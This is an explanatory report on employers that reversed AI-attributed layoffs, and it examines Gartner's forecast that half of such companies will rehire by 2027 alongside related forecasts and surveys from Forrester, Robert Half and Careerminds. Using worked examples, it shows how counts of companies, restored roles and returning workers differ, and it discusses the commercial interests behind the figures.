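# Employers that reversed AI layoffs, and Gartner's forecast of rehiring by 2027

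## What was reported in June 2026, and what counts as a reversed AI layoff?

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many employers have cut jobs and named artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason. Some later hired people to do the same work again, which the press calls the "AI boomerang". In June 2026, three news outlets published figures on these reversals. Two said they involved about a third of the employers that had cut jobs for AI, and the other said half of all AI job cuts would be reversed by 2027. The figures came mostly from companies that sell advice, recruitment or help with layoffs, and they do not all measure the same thing.

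On 9 June, the technology news site TechSpot reported that "in some studies" roughly a third of companies that had tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some of them or expressed regret. The article drew on several sources. Forrester, a market research and advisory firm, had predicted in late 2025 that employers would quietly reverse about half of AI-attributed layoffs. Gartner (2026), another such firm, had forecast in February that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. A survey of some 2,000 hiring managers by Robert Half, a staffing firm, found that about 29% of companies had rehired for roles they had eliminated, a figure TechSpot took from the magazine Fast Company. TechSpot also cited a November report on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, which showed that rehiring was rising. This was probably the analysis behind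 Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). However, a general rise in rehiring may have nothing to do with AI, depending on why the rehired workers had left.

On 17 June, the consumer technology site Tom's Guide published *Half of AI job cuts will be reversed by 2027* by its AI editor, Amanda Caswell, who relied only on Gartner. The headline refers to half of job cuts, but the article is about half of the *companies* that replaced customer service workers with AI. Caswell wrote that these companies would hire "them" back, meaning the replaced workers, whereas Gartner had written only of hiring staff for similar functions under different job titles. Caswell added that the companies with the strongest returns from AI are often not the ones making the deepest cuts. Gartner's February release doesn't mention returns, but the point matches a separate Gartner study that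 Fortune (2026) described in May, in which the companies with the highest gains used AI to make their workers more productive. Caswell also wrote that AI's failure was not the reason for the pivot, but Gartner analyst Emily Potosky had said more bluntly in February that AI "simply isn't mature enough" to replace service workers fully.

The last of the three was WPXI's *Companies that eliminated positions because of AI now looking to rehire employees* (2026), a consumer segment broadcast on Pittsburgh television on 25 June that included advice on cover letters and interviews. Dawn Fay, an executive at Robert Half, told WPXI that 32% of US hiring managers had eliminated positions after implementing AI and were now rehiring for those roles or similar ones. The station also reported that "nearly 90,000" jobs had been cut because of AI so far that year, citing an unnamed Chicago outplacement firm.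 That figure matches the 87,714 in the May issue of Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026).

The three stories overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. TechSpot and Tom's Guide both used the same Gartner forecast, and TechSpot and WPXI both used Robert Half's survey work. The "half" figure is a prediction from both Gartner and Forrester, while the "third" figure describes what survey respondents said they had already done or felt.

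### Who produces the figures

Employers have much less reason to announce that they reversed a job cut than to announce the cut itself, which investors often welcome. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, an Associated Press article, wrote that it is hard to know how common reversals are. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a British maker of employment tests, told Bussewitz that shareholders may love a cut that the company then has to undo quietly. Because so little is on the public record, most of the figures come from surveys and forecasts published by firms that have something to sell.

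Gartner and Forrester are research firms that sell reports and advice, largely to executives. They issue predictions to the press partly to advertise their longer, paid reports. Gartner calls itself a partner to "C-Level executives and technology providers", so it advises both companies that buy AI and companies that sell it.

Robert Half's *Navigating the AI era* reports that 32% of those who eliminated positions after implementing AI have since added them back. Robert Half is a staffing firm, so it earns money when employers hire. The same page reports that 67% are more likely to turn to a staffing firm for help with AI-related hiring problems, and it invites readers to hire through Robert Half. An independent research firm conducted the surveys, which gives some protection against bias, but Robert Half developed them.

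Employers pay outplacement firms to help dismissed staff find new jobs. One such firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, is best known for its monthly count of announced US job cuts. Another, Careerminds, surveyed 600 human resources (HR) professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year and published the results in *AI-led layoffs* (2026). The page describes how badly layoffs can go and ends by recommending Careerminds' own product for planning them more carefully.

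Makers of workforce software have a similar interest. Orgvue, which sells a platform for designing and planning organisations, surveyed 300 HR managers for *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). In it, its chief product officer, Jessica Modrall, concluded that companies that deploy AI without understanding the work in detail have "a workforce intelligence problem", and workforce intelligence is roughly what Orgvue sells.

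These commercial interests are a reason to read the survey questions closely, but they don't make the answers false. Companies that sell recruiting services, software or advice gain more from asking about rehiring and regret than from asking how many cuts went as planned. Careerminds did ask about cuts that went as planned, and about a fifth of its respondents said that AI had fully replaced the roles without operational trouble.

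### What makes a job cut an AI cut

An AI-attributed job cut is one for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI does the work afterwards. The definition relies on the employer's word because outsiders can seldom check anything more. Challenger's count also tallies the reasons that companies give. Some of those reasons may be false. According to ITPro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that some employers engage in "AI washing" by naming AI as the reason for cuts that have other causes.

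Employers that honestly attribute layoffs to AI can be describing quite different events. In the simplest case, AI already does the work. A company installs a chatbot that handles most of the routine questions, then dismisses some of the people who used to answer them.

Other employers cut jobs in anticipation of what AI might soon be able to do. In the Harvard Business Review article *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) drew this conclusion from a survey of executives. Similarly, in Orgvue's survey, 23% of the companies that had made layoffs said they had relied on general assumptions about AI without analysing the particular roles.

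Employers can also cut jobs to pay for data centers, chips and software licences for AI, even when AI takes over none of the work. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in the April issue of its *Challenger Report* that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. CBS News reported that some technology firms describe their own cuts as a shift of spending from labor to AI.

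The difference matters because a later rehiring means something different in each situation. If AI was doing the work, an employer that rehires has learned something about the quality of the AI's output or how much oversight it needs, meaning the human work of checking, correcting and taking responsibility for that output. If the employer cut jobs because it expected AI to do the work, rehiring shows that the expectation was wrong or premature, and the AI may never have been tried on the job. If it cut jobs to fund AI, new hiring may mean only that the budget has recovered. Rehiring is therefore not always proof that AI failed at the job, and there is no way to tell from the published figures how often it is.

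The wording of the surveys does not show what role AI played in the job cuts. Robert Half's figure covers positions that employers eliminated "after implementing AI", which does not establish that AI was the cause. In Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*, Challenger explained the rise in job cuts in November 2026 by citing "companies reorganizing around automation and AI". That phrase could describe a company that already uses a chatbot to answer the telephone or one that only hopes to buy a chatbot.

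### What a reversal can count

A reversal occurs when an employer hires people for work it had cut because of AI. A restored role is a position that the employer cut and later refilled, under the same or another title, with the former worker or someone else. A returning worker is a laid-off person whom the same employer rehires.

A hypothetical firm cuts 100 jobs and names AI as the reason. A year later, it refills 20 of them, five with people it had laid off and 15 with newcomers.

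| What is counted | Calculation | Rate of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that rehired at all | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Roles restored | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Laid-off workers who returned | 5 of 100 | 5% |

All three rates correctly describe the same event. The firm would answer yes to a survey question about whether it had rehired, and would give the same answer if it had restored one job or all 100. But it still has 80 fewer jobs than before the layoffs, and 95 of the people it dismissed have not come back.

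Published figures use each of these counts. Gartner's February forecast is about companies, as is Orgvue's finding that 32% of the organizations that made redundancies because they expected AI to cut costs had to rehire. Careerminds asked what share of the cut roles an employer had refilled. Forrester forecasts that half of AI-attributed layoffs will be "quietly reversed", as quoted in HCAMag's *When AI redundancies backfire*. Because that forecast is about layoffs, it would have suited the Tom's Guide headline better than the Gartner forecast that Tom's Guide used. In September 2026, Gartner (2026) added a prediction about people, that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because AI replaced them.

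Much of the confusion comes from the word "rehire", which can mean taking back the same person or filling the same post. Fay told WPXI that companies were "bringing employees back into the organization", while Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* reported that employers eliminated positions and "later added those roles back". The headline of Stan (2026), *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, refers to people, but the article reported Forrester's expectation that the jobs will return offshore or at lower wages. A job that moves offshore will usually go to someone other than the person AI replaced.

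The nicknames also differ in whether they refer to people or roles. SHL uses "AI rebounding" to mean that a company asks for the same person it had replaced. HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* uses "correction hires" to refer to roles, and the survey behind the article covers both the eliminated roles and "very similar ones".

If a firm dismissed 20 service workers and then hired 20 people to check a chatbot's answers, some managers would call those jobs restored and others would call them new. Gartner expects the jobs to return under different titles, which makes it even harder for an outsider to match a new job to an old one. Survey respondents decide for themselves what counts as restored, so counts of restored roles are probably less precise than they look, even when reported to a decimal place.

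Headlines about surveys can easily obscure which group a percentage describes. According to the headline of Hong (2026), *'AI rebounding'*, in Fortune, nearly 20% of US workers *replaced by AI* are being asked back. The SmarterArticles blog post *AI Rebounding* (2026) instead bases the same SHL survey's figure on all 1,029 American respondents, who were all in work at the time. It reports that nearly one in five of them said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. On either reading, respondents reported being asked back, which does not mean that they returned.

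Regret should be counted separately from rehiring, because an employer can regret a layoff without hiring anyone back. TechSpot combined the two when it wrote that a third of companies had rehired or expressed regret. ITPro mentions a survey in which a third of UK technology leaders had cut staff in favour of AI and later regretted it, but that figure doesn't measure rehiring. HRreview's *AI regret* describes an earlier Orgvue survey of 1,000 senior decision makers, in which 39% had made redundancies after introducing AI and 55% of those admitted mistakes in their choices. "More than half" is accurate for the employers that cut jobs, but those who admitted mistakes were about 21% of everyone surveyed.

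Regret also doesn't always mean wishing the workers had been kept. Careerminds announced that nine in ten companies would rethink their AI layoffs, but half of its respondents wanted only selective changes, such as cutting different roles. Those executives may regret whom they laid off and still leave every post empty. Other employers rehire with little regret, and about a quarter of organizations told Careerminds they had come out ahead financially even after paying to bring roles back.

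## What did Gartner forecast, and does it mean half of the job cuts?

On 2 February 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the "companies that attributed headcount reduction to AI" would "rehire staff to perform similar functions, but under different job titles". Gartner very likely meant only companies that cut customer service staff, although the quoted sentence doesn't limit the forecast to them. The title of the press release does, and the release came from Gartner's customer service and support practice. Both analysts who comment in it work in that practice, and its only survey figures come from people who run customer service departments.

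Press coverage soon dropped that limit. National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* applied the forecast to firms in general, and its headline also described hiring for similar work as rehiring the people who had been laid off.

The forecast rests partly on the reasons for the layoffs, as well as on AI doing the work badly. Kathy Ross, one of the two analysts, said in the release that broader economic conditions, and not automation alone, had influenced most recent cuts. iTnews Asia's *Half of firms that cut customer service staff due to AI* gives more detail, attributing most layoffs in 2025 to earlier over-hiring, badly managed costs and a wish to fund future technology. If that is right, AI never took over much of the dismissed workers' work, customers now expect more than before, and companies will eventually need staff to do it.

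That argument is sensible, but it makes the forecast weaker evidence about AI, since a better economy alone could lead employers to hire again.

### The survey of 321 service leaders

In the same release, Gartner reported that 20% of the 321 customer service leaders it surveyed in October 2025 had reduced staffing because of AI. That result does not measure rehiring, so the 50% in the forecast is the analysts' judgement about the future, not a survey finding. News stories often print the two numbers side by side.

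About 64 of the 321 leaders, or a fifth, had cut staff because of AI. If the forecast of half rehiring held for them, about 32 companies, or a tenth of the total, would rehire. The other nine-tenths of service organisations would have no reversal, mostly because they had made no such cut.

The number of organisations that could reverse a cut may have grown since then. In April, Gartner (2026) released more results from the survey, which showed that 31% of the leaders had already made frontline layoffs in response to AI or planned to by the end of March 2027. If all of those plans went ahead and half of the companies later rehired, about 15% of service organisations would have reversed a cut.

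Gartner (2025) first published the survey in December, stressing that 55% of leaders had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. Some of those companies might have hired more people without AI. The forecast leaves these companies out because they can't restore jobs they never created.

It is also unclear how many of the reductions were layoffs. According to the trade site SalesTechStar, 63% of the leaders in the survey were shrinking their frontline staff through attrition (not replacing people who leave), while 20% said they had cut staff because of AI. Some of the 63% may have had reasons other than AI, or may have only just begun shrinking. But Gartner's forecast refers to "headcount reduction", which is broad enough to include attrition. A company that never laid anyone off could therefore count towards Gartner's 50% if it shrank its service staff through attrition, gave AI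 as the reason and started hiring again in 2027.

### From half of the companies to half of the job cuts

Suppose that 100 firms each cut 100 service jobs and name AI as the reason. By the deadline, 50 of the firms have each restored 20 jobs. Gartner's forecast would be exactly right, because half of the firms have rehired, but only 1,000 of the 10,000 lost jobs, or 10%, would have come back.

Gartner did not say how many jobs it expected each company to restore, and the result depends heavily on that number.

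| Jobs restored by each of the 50 firms | Total restored | Share of the 10,000 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 25% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 50% |

Gartner's forecast is correct in every row of the table. If all the firms cut the same number of jobs, the share of jobs restored equals the share of firms that rehire multiplied by the average share of their cuts that those firms restore. When half of the firms rehire, half of the jobs return only if those firms restore every job they cut.

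Real firms differ in size, so the share of jobs that return could be higher or lower. If the 50 rehiring firms had made 9,000 of the 10,000 cuts, they could bring back half of all the jobs by refilling about 56% of their own. If they had made only 1,000 of the cuts, they could refill every one and only 10% of all the jobs would return. Many jobs could also return even if the forecast is wrong. If every firm had cut the same number of jobs, and 40 firms refilled all of theirs while the other 60 refilled none, 40% of the jobs would return.

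So the Tom's Guide headline does not follow from the forecast the article cites. Other writers have merged Gartner's forecast with Forrester's, which has the same number but is about layoffs. HCAMag wrote that Forrester "reaches a similar conclusion" to Gartner's. Ellison went further in *The Great AI Rehire*, writing that both firms had concluded that companies would reverse over 50% of AI-attributed layoffs by 2027. Gartner did not forecast what share of layoffs would be reversed, and Forrester's forecast didn't mention 2027.

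### Forrester's forecast

In its blog post *Predictions 2026*, Forrester expected half of the layoffs that employers attribute to AI "to be quietly reversed, with jobs returning offshore or at lower wages". The post sets no deadline beyond the year in its title. Forrester had scheduled the public launch of its 2026 predictions for 28 October 2025, with most of the reports going to clients a week earlier, according to *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?*. By 13 January 2026, Forrester had changed "half" to "over half" in *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, a press release about a different report, without explaining the change.

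Forrester's claim is much stronger than Gartner's. In the example of the 100 firms, Gartner's forecast requires 50 firms to hire somebody, while Forrester's requires about 5,000 jobs to return. If 50 firms restored 20 jobs each, Gartner would be right, but only 1,000 jobs would return, far fewer than Forrester predicted. Forrester's wording is not perfectly clear either, since "layoffs" could mean rounds of cuts instead of single jobs, but the phrase about "jobs returning" suggests that Forrester was counting jobs.

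The reversal Forrester describes may also mean hiring other people rather than bringing back those who lost their jobs. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* quotes the client report's prediction that much of the work would go to cheaper human workers "under the guise of AI". The report's example was Amazon's technology for shops without tills, which ITPro says relied largely on remote workers in India. Forrester called such people "ghost workers" and expected more employers to hire them because AI was not ready to do the job.

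Forrester would therefore count a layoff as reversed if a company dismissed a service worker in Ohio and paid someone abroad less to do the same work. Its prediction doesn't show whether employers are in fact sending restored work offshore. Some later reports made the forecast sound firmer than it was. TechSpot wrote that, according to Forrester, "most companies" would turn to cheaper offshore labor, but the original post said "offshore or at lower wages" and gave no share for either. The headline of Stan's August article described the rehiring as already under way.

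Forrester's word "quietly" also makes the forecast hard to check. If employers hide their reversals, and even pass off human work as AI, there will be very little public evidence of whether the forecast was right. The firm's figure of 55% for employers that regretted such layoffs does not show how many reversed them.

### Gartner's forecasts before and after February

The February forecast is part of a series that began when Gartner (2025) predicted on 10 June that by 2027 half of the organisations that expected to reduce their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. This forecast is about cuts that never happen, so there would be nobody to rehire. The supporting evidence was thin. In a March 2025 poll of 163 service leaders, 95% planned to keep human service workers, but a company can keep some of them and still dismiss most. Gartner's analysts were already thinking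 about rehiring, since the June release promoted a client report called "Rehiring Human Agents to Replace AI is 2025's Latest Trend".

Gartner (2025) predicted on 10 September that by 2028 no company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, would have fully eliminated human customer service. This is the safest of the forecasts because it would still hold if a company cut its service staff from 5,000 people to 50. Ross said in the same release that Gartner expected companies to employ fewer service workers.

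A year later, on 9 September 2026, Gartner (2026) made a prediction about other parts of the firm. It told chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's technology, that by 2029 firms would need to rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced. Gibson (2026), in *A third of employees laid off due to AI*, reported Gartner's reasoning that cuts reduce a company's supply of future talent and its knowledge of how things work, and that competition for the people it needs will make hiring them more expensive because the labour force is flat or shrinking worldwide.

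At the end of October, Gartner (2026) repeated the 30% figure for heads of human resources, but it now predicted that the dismissed employees would "be rehired", where in September it had written that they would "need to be rehired". The difference matters because an employer can need people without hiring them, and only the hiring is visible from outside. Gartner also added a condition in the October title, that this would happen if organisations did not overhaul their workforce planning. In a July 2026 survey of 297 heads of human resources, it had found that only 19% of organisations had planning practices that worked well, so it evidently thought most had a lot to change.

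| Published | Firm | Forecast | What it counts | Scope | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Gartner | 50% abandon planned cuts | Organisations that expected large cuts | Customer service | 2027 |
| September 2025 | Gartner | None fully eliminates human service | Fortune 500 companies | Customer service | 2028 |
| October 2025 | Forrester | 50% quietly reversed | AI-attributed layoffs | All work | None given; a prediction for 2026 |
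| February 2026 | Gartner | 50% rehire under different job titles | Companies that attributed cuts to AI | Customer service, according to the title | 2027 |
| September 2026 | Gartner | 30% will need to be rehired | Employees replaced by AI | All work | 2029 |
| October 2026 | Gartner | 30% rehired, unless planning changes | Employees replaced by AI | All work | 2029 |

The autumn forecast of 30% by 2029 is better read as a separate prediction than as a reduction of February's 50% by 2027, because the February forecast counts companies and covers only customer service, while the autumn one counts employees in all kinds of work. Gartner did not withdraw or even mention the February forecast in its October release. Both could come true. In the example of 100 firms that each dismissed 100 people, 50 firms might restore a total of 1,000 jobs by 2027, and further hiring might raise the total to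 3,000, or 30%, by 2029. If only those 50 firms rehired, each would have to bring back 60 of the 100 people it had dismissed. The autumn forecast therefore implies either that companies will reverse more of their cuts than the February one requires or that more companies will rehire.

The 30% figure is still hard to reconcile with the Tom's Guide headline. If Gartner had believed in February that half of the cut jobs would return by 2027, it would be strange for it to expect only 30% of the people back by 2029. Both could be true if newcomers filled many of the restored roles. But Gartner may have been counting posts rather than people. It wrote of rehiring "employees", but the higher costs it warned of, for recruitment, training and onboarding, are largely the costs of bringing in newcomers.

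Some news reports then rounded the figure. The headlines of Gibson's article and Cawley's *A costly mistake?* (2026) both said "a third" of employees. Dhruvaraj (2026) kept the original number in *30% of AI-displaced workers may need to be rehired by 2029*. The rounding is slight, but the new figure appeared only three months after TechSpot and WPXI had reported an unrelated survey figure that was also a third.

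### How Gartner makes predictions, and who checks them

Gartner internally calls its predictions "strategic planning assumptions". In *100 Data & Analytics Predictions Through 2026*, a webinar for Gartner's clients, Gartner analyst Alan Duncan described them as statements of the firm's positions and advice about the future (Duncan, 2022). He said their point "is not to be right!" but to provoke thinking, and that predictions about the more distant future were less likely to come true. He also polled the audience on how they used the predictions, and one option was as "quotable quotes" that lend credibility to a business case.

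A planning exercise of that kind, in which managers imagine that they will need the staff again and consider what that would cost, can help a company decide how many service workers to dismiss. The exercise works about as well if the true figure turns out to be 35% or 65%, but a newspaper reader who takes 50% for an estimate would be seriously misled by an error of that size. Gartner did not explain in the February release how it had arrived at the number or how confident it was.

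In Gartner's top predictions for 2019, Plummer, Brethenoux and colleagues advised clients to watch for "near-term flags" that show whether a prediction is becoming more or less likely to come true. Gartner may have set such flags for the rehiring forecast, but its public release doesn't include any.

When the technology magazine Tech Monitor asked the large analyst firms how they made predictions, Gartner pointed to its "rigorous" peer review, which takes place before publication. An analyst at Forrester said the firm also reviews each year's predictions after the year ends. Forrester publishes some of the results, and its review of 2025 listed four hits and two misses. These were only a selection, so they can't be used to work out a success rate, and Forrester's marking was generous in places. For example, it had predicted that three out of four companies that built ambitious systems of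 AI agents on their own would fail. It counted this as a hit, citing an MIT report about returns on generative AI in general and its own estimate that AI agents were doing about as badly.

Rivals and columnists have complained for years about the lack of scoring for analysts' forecasts. *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, from the smaller analyst firm Nucleus Research, said its writer had yet to see a track record from Gartner, Forrester or IDC, and put Nucleus' own accuracy at 94.2% over 120 predictions. Nucleus is not a neutral judge, because it scored its own predictions. But an undated column on the software site DevX also complained that analyst firms rarely compare their old predictions with the data.

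Some of Gartner's wrong forecasts are publicly known because other data contradicted them. Tech Monitor recalled that in early 2009 Gartner projected the sharpest decline ever in personal computer sales, then later that year reported the strongest growth in seven years. The rehiring forecast is harder to check because nobody counts restored service jobs the way firms count computer shipments every quarter.

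### What it would take to settle the forecast

To test the February forecast properly, a researcher would need a list, fixed before the rehiring began, of companies that had attributed cuts to service jobs to AI. The researcher would also need to know how many jobs each company cut, how many people it has hired since, and what work those people do. Payroll records with job descriptions would be the best source. Job advertisements would be less reliable, since companies advertise posts that they never fill.

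Gartner could partly test its forecast by following up with the 321 leaders it surveyed in October 2025, but only about 64 of them had cut staff because of AI. Even if all 64 answered and were a random sample of such companies, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, so a result of 50% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 38% to 62%. Gartner would also need to ask how many jobs each company had restored, because the share of companies that rehired doesn't show how many of the lost jobs came back.

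The deadline is vague too. "By 2027" can mean by 1 January 2027 or by the end of that year, and the forecast may well come true by the later date but not by the earlier one. In February 2026, National Technology News took it to mean "by next year", which is just as ambiguous, while Outsource Accelerator's *AI-led customer service layoffs set to reverse by 2027* took it to mean within three years.

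The phrase "different job titles" is even harder to interpret, because companies are also creating new titles for reasons unrelated to reversing layoffs. CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* reported from the same October survey that over 70% of service leaders were moving service workers into entirely new roles. A company that retitles its remaining staff and then hires a few more people under the new titles would look much like one that regretted its cuts.

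Ordinary turnover makes the test easier to pass. A company that cuts 100 of its 500 service workers still employs 400, and some of them will leave every year. When it replaces them, it is hiring people for similar functions. Gartner presumably did not mean to count these replacements, but it set no minimum number of hires and did not require the total staff to grow. The share of companies found to have rehired by 2027 could therefore range from nearly all, if any similar hire counts, to very few, if each new post must be shown to match an old one.

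### Gartner's interest and its access to clients

Gartner wrote the February release to produce headlines, and used it to advertise a client report called "Set a Workforce Reduction Strategy Before Headlines Influence Your C-Suite". The October release shows Gartner's commercial interest most clearly. In it, Gartner predicted costly rehiring if organisations did not overhaul their workforce planning, introduced its new framework for that planning, and advertised a conference in Sydney where its analysts would discuss the subject. The forecast depends on employers failing to overhaul their planning, which is the problem the framework is meant to solve. This condition also makes the forecast hard to disprove, because if few workers return by 2029, Gartner can say that employers took its advice.

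This interest gives Gartner a reason to say that companies are using AI badly and need help to use it well, rather than that AI has failed, since Gartner also sells advice on how to adopt AI. The recommendations in all of the releases roughly match this message, which also runs through the Gartner study of returns on AI that Fortune described. The message may be correct, but a firm that sells planning advice would probably have reached it either way.

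The best reason to take the forecast seriously, despite its vague wording, is that Gartner could have noticed a wave of reversals well before it showed up in public figures. Its analysts hear things that outsiders do not. The firm told Tech Monitor that it had more than 14,000 client enterprises in 100 countries, and Gartner (2026) advertises confidential one-to-one consultations with its analysts. A head of customer service who is quietly refilling posts has good reason to discuss it with an adviser and keep it from the press.

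Those conversations are still a skewed sample. Companies with a problem are more likely to ask for advice than companies whose cuts went smoothly, and only companies that can afford the fees become clients. Greg Morley, the chief information officer of a British property services group, told Tech Monitor that analysts' predictions lean towards the "big spenders". Because the consultations are confidential, nobody outside Gartner can tell whether the 50% is based on hundreds of conversations or a handful.

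## Where does the figure of one third come from?

At least four employer surveys contain a result close to a third. In three, 32% or 34% of respondents whose employers had cut jobs said the employer later hired for those jobs again. In the fourth, about a third of organisations had restored between a quarter and half of the roles they cut, and slightly more than a third had restored over half.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Base of the percentage | Result |
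|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, US | Published by June 2026 | More than 2,000 hiring managers | Managers who eliminated positions after implementing AI | 32% added them back |
| Robert Half, Canada, in HR Reporter | 2026 | 1,365 hiring managers | The same | 34% added them or similar ones back |
| Orgvue, US | September 2025 | 300 HR managers | Organisations that made redundancies expecting AI to save money | 32% had to rehire |
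| Careerminds | February 2026 | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs | Organisations that made AI-led layoffs | 32.7% restored 25–50% of the roles; 35.6% restored more than half |

The figure spread in June 2026 mainly through Robert Half's US survey. WPXI (2026) relied entirely on that survey, and TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* named no other employer survey of past rehiring.

### Two readings of Robert Half's US result

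Robert Half has published this result in two versions with different meanings. It reports on one web page that 32% of those "who eliminated positions after implementing AI" have since added them back. It wrote in a separate article that "3 in 10 employers" had eliminated positions and later restored them. The first figure is a share of only the managers whose employers had cut positions, while the second is a share of all employers, including those that cut nothing.

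If 3 in 10 of all employers cut and restored positions, that makes about 600 of 2,000 managers. The 32% version can't be converted into a total without knowing how many of the managers had cut positions, and neither page contains that number. Other surveys offer a rough guide. Gartner reported that 20% of customer service leaders had cut staff because of AI, and Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reported that 39% of senior business leaders had made redundancies because of AI.

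| Share of the 2,000 managers who cut positions | Managers who cut | Managers who restored, at 32% | Share of all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 128 | 6% |
| 39% | 780 | 250 | 12% |
| 94% | 1,875 | 600 | 30% |

The bottom row shows what must hold for both versions to be true. If the 600 managers are 32% of those who cut positions, then 1,875 of the 2,000, or 94%, must have cut positions. That is very hard to believe, because only 88% of managers told Robert Half that their teams were using AI at all. The article with the "3 in 10 employers" also argues that teams are working differently but "not necessarily with fewer people", which would be strange if nearly every employer had cut jobs.

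The simplest explanation is that someone rounded 32% to "3 in 10" and left out the rest of the sentence. Robert Half's later statements fit this. In June its executive Dawn Fay cited the 32% to WPXI as a share of those who had eliminated positions. In August the firm's press release for British readers, *Is the UK set for a wave of AI correction recruitment?* (ResponseSource), applied the 32% to US hiring managers "who eliminated a role primarily because of AI".

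Another possibility is that Robert Half asked every manager whose team used AI whether the employer had cut positions and then restored them. The 32% would then be a share of the 88% who use AI, or 28% of all managers, which is close to the 29% "of surveyed companies" that TechSpot took from Fast Company. Robert Half may have asked the question the same way in Canada. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI driving hiring growth* gives the size of the Canadian survey as 1,500 managers, while HR Reporter gives 1,365. The smaller number is 91% of the larger, which is about the share of managers one would expect to be using AI. But the two numbers may come from separate surveys.

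Only the questionnaire could settle this, and Robert Half's web pages and press release do not include it. The narrower reading, a third of those who had cut positions, is safer because it is a weaker claim and Robert Half's fullest description of the result supports it.

The web page and the August release also describe the cuts differently. On the web page, managers had eliminated positions "after" implementing AI, and in the release they had done so "primarily because of" it. The first description would cover many more cuts, because it doesn't require AI to be the cause. Both versions give the same figure of 32%, so at least one description is imprecise. TechSpot wrote that companies had rehired for "the exact same roles", but Robert Half's release includes similar ones.

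Robert Half also counts each manager who responded as an employer. A hiring manager in the accounts department of a company with 5,000 staff may not know that the legal department cut and refilled posts. Two respondents could work for the same company. The sample includes businesses with as few as ten employees, where "eliminated positions" might mean one person.

Later accounts often didn't specify which employers the figure covered. In *Canadian Employers “Underestimated” AI Oversight, Rehiring Staff in 2026*, the Canadian law firm Samfiru Tumarkin LLP wrote that "more than one-third of Canadian businesses" were rehiring. If the figure covers only employers that cut positions after adopting AI, and a fifth of Canadian employers did so, the share of all Canadian employers would be about 7%. *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's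 Information Age, limited the result to companies that had eliminated roles primarily because of AI.

TechSpot also reported that rehiring was most common in finance (44%), followed by human resources (35%) and technology (32%), with marketing, legal, healthcare, administrative and customer support work close behind. Customer support is not near the top, even though Gartner's forecast is about that field. But the differences may be partly chance. If the 2,000 managers were spread evenly over the eight fields, there would be 250 in each. If a fifth of them had cut positions, the finance figure would be based on 50 people and have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, more than the gap between finance and human resources.

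### Why managers said they added roles back

Robert Half also asked managers why the roles had returned. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* prints all eight reasons from the Canadian list, and TechSpot gave three of the American reasons.

| Reason for restoring the role | Canada | US |
|---|---|---|
| AI needed more human oversight and quality control than expected | 38% | 38% |
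| Business demand grew and required more capacity | 38% | Not reported |
| The role involved managing relationships | 37% | Not reported |
| Teams had not fully or consistently adopted the AI tools | 37% | Not reported |
| The role required institutional knowledge or context | 36% | About 40% |
| Productivity gains were smaller than expected | 35% | 35% |
| Risk or compliance concerns emerged without a human in the role | 35% | Not reported |
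| Remaining staff suffered burnout or strain | 33% | Not reported |

TechSpot presented the American percentages as shares of all 2,000 managers. That is probably wrong, because only managers who have restored a role can give a reason for restoring it.

The Canadian shares add up to 289%, so the average manager chose about three reasons. The most common reason is only five points ahead of the least common, so their order means very little. If a fifth of the 1,365 managers had cut positions and 34% of those had restored them, about 93 people would have answered this question, and the margin of error on each percentage would be around ten points. Even if 34% of all 1,365 had restored roles, the margin would be over four points.

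Three of the eight reasons don't show AI doing the work badly. A company whose orders have grown may need another accountant even if its AI performs as planned. If teams never properly adopted the tools, that is evidence about the company's management more than about the technology. Burnout among the remaining staff suggests that the company cut too many people, which can happen in any round of layoffs. The other five reasons do concern the limits of AI or the cost of supervising it. Managers could pick several reasons, and some of the 38% who chose higher demand surely chose oversight as well, so we can't subtract that 38% and count the rest as failures of AI.

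In its August release, Robert Half gave one list of top reasons for the two countries together, naming oversight, relationship management, institutional knowledge and risk or compliance concerns. The list left out higher demand, which had tied for first place in Canada, three points above risk and compliance. American managers may have ranked demand much lower, but a staffing firm would also prefer to publish a list of things that only a person can provide.

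The restored roles may also differ from the old ones. Deborah Bottineau, a managing director at Robert Half, told HRD that employers may be "recreating roles with broader or more strategic scope" and that many of the positions now require AI skills. Some managers who reported adding a position back may therefore have created a job that the dismissed worker would have needed training to do.

### Careerminds' higher rates of rehiring

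Careerminds surveyed 600 people whose organisations had made layoffs in the previous year, though not necessarily because of AI. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026), 78.8% of them, or about 473, attributed the layoffs to technological advances such as AI. Careerminds describes its rehiring figures as shares of the companies that had "conducted AI-led layoffs", so they should be percentages of about 473 respondents, not 600.

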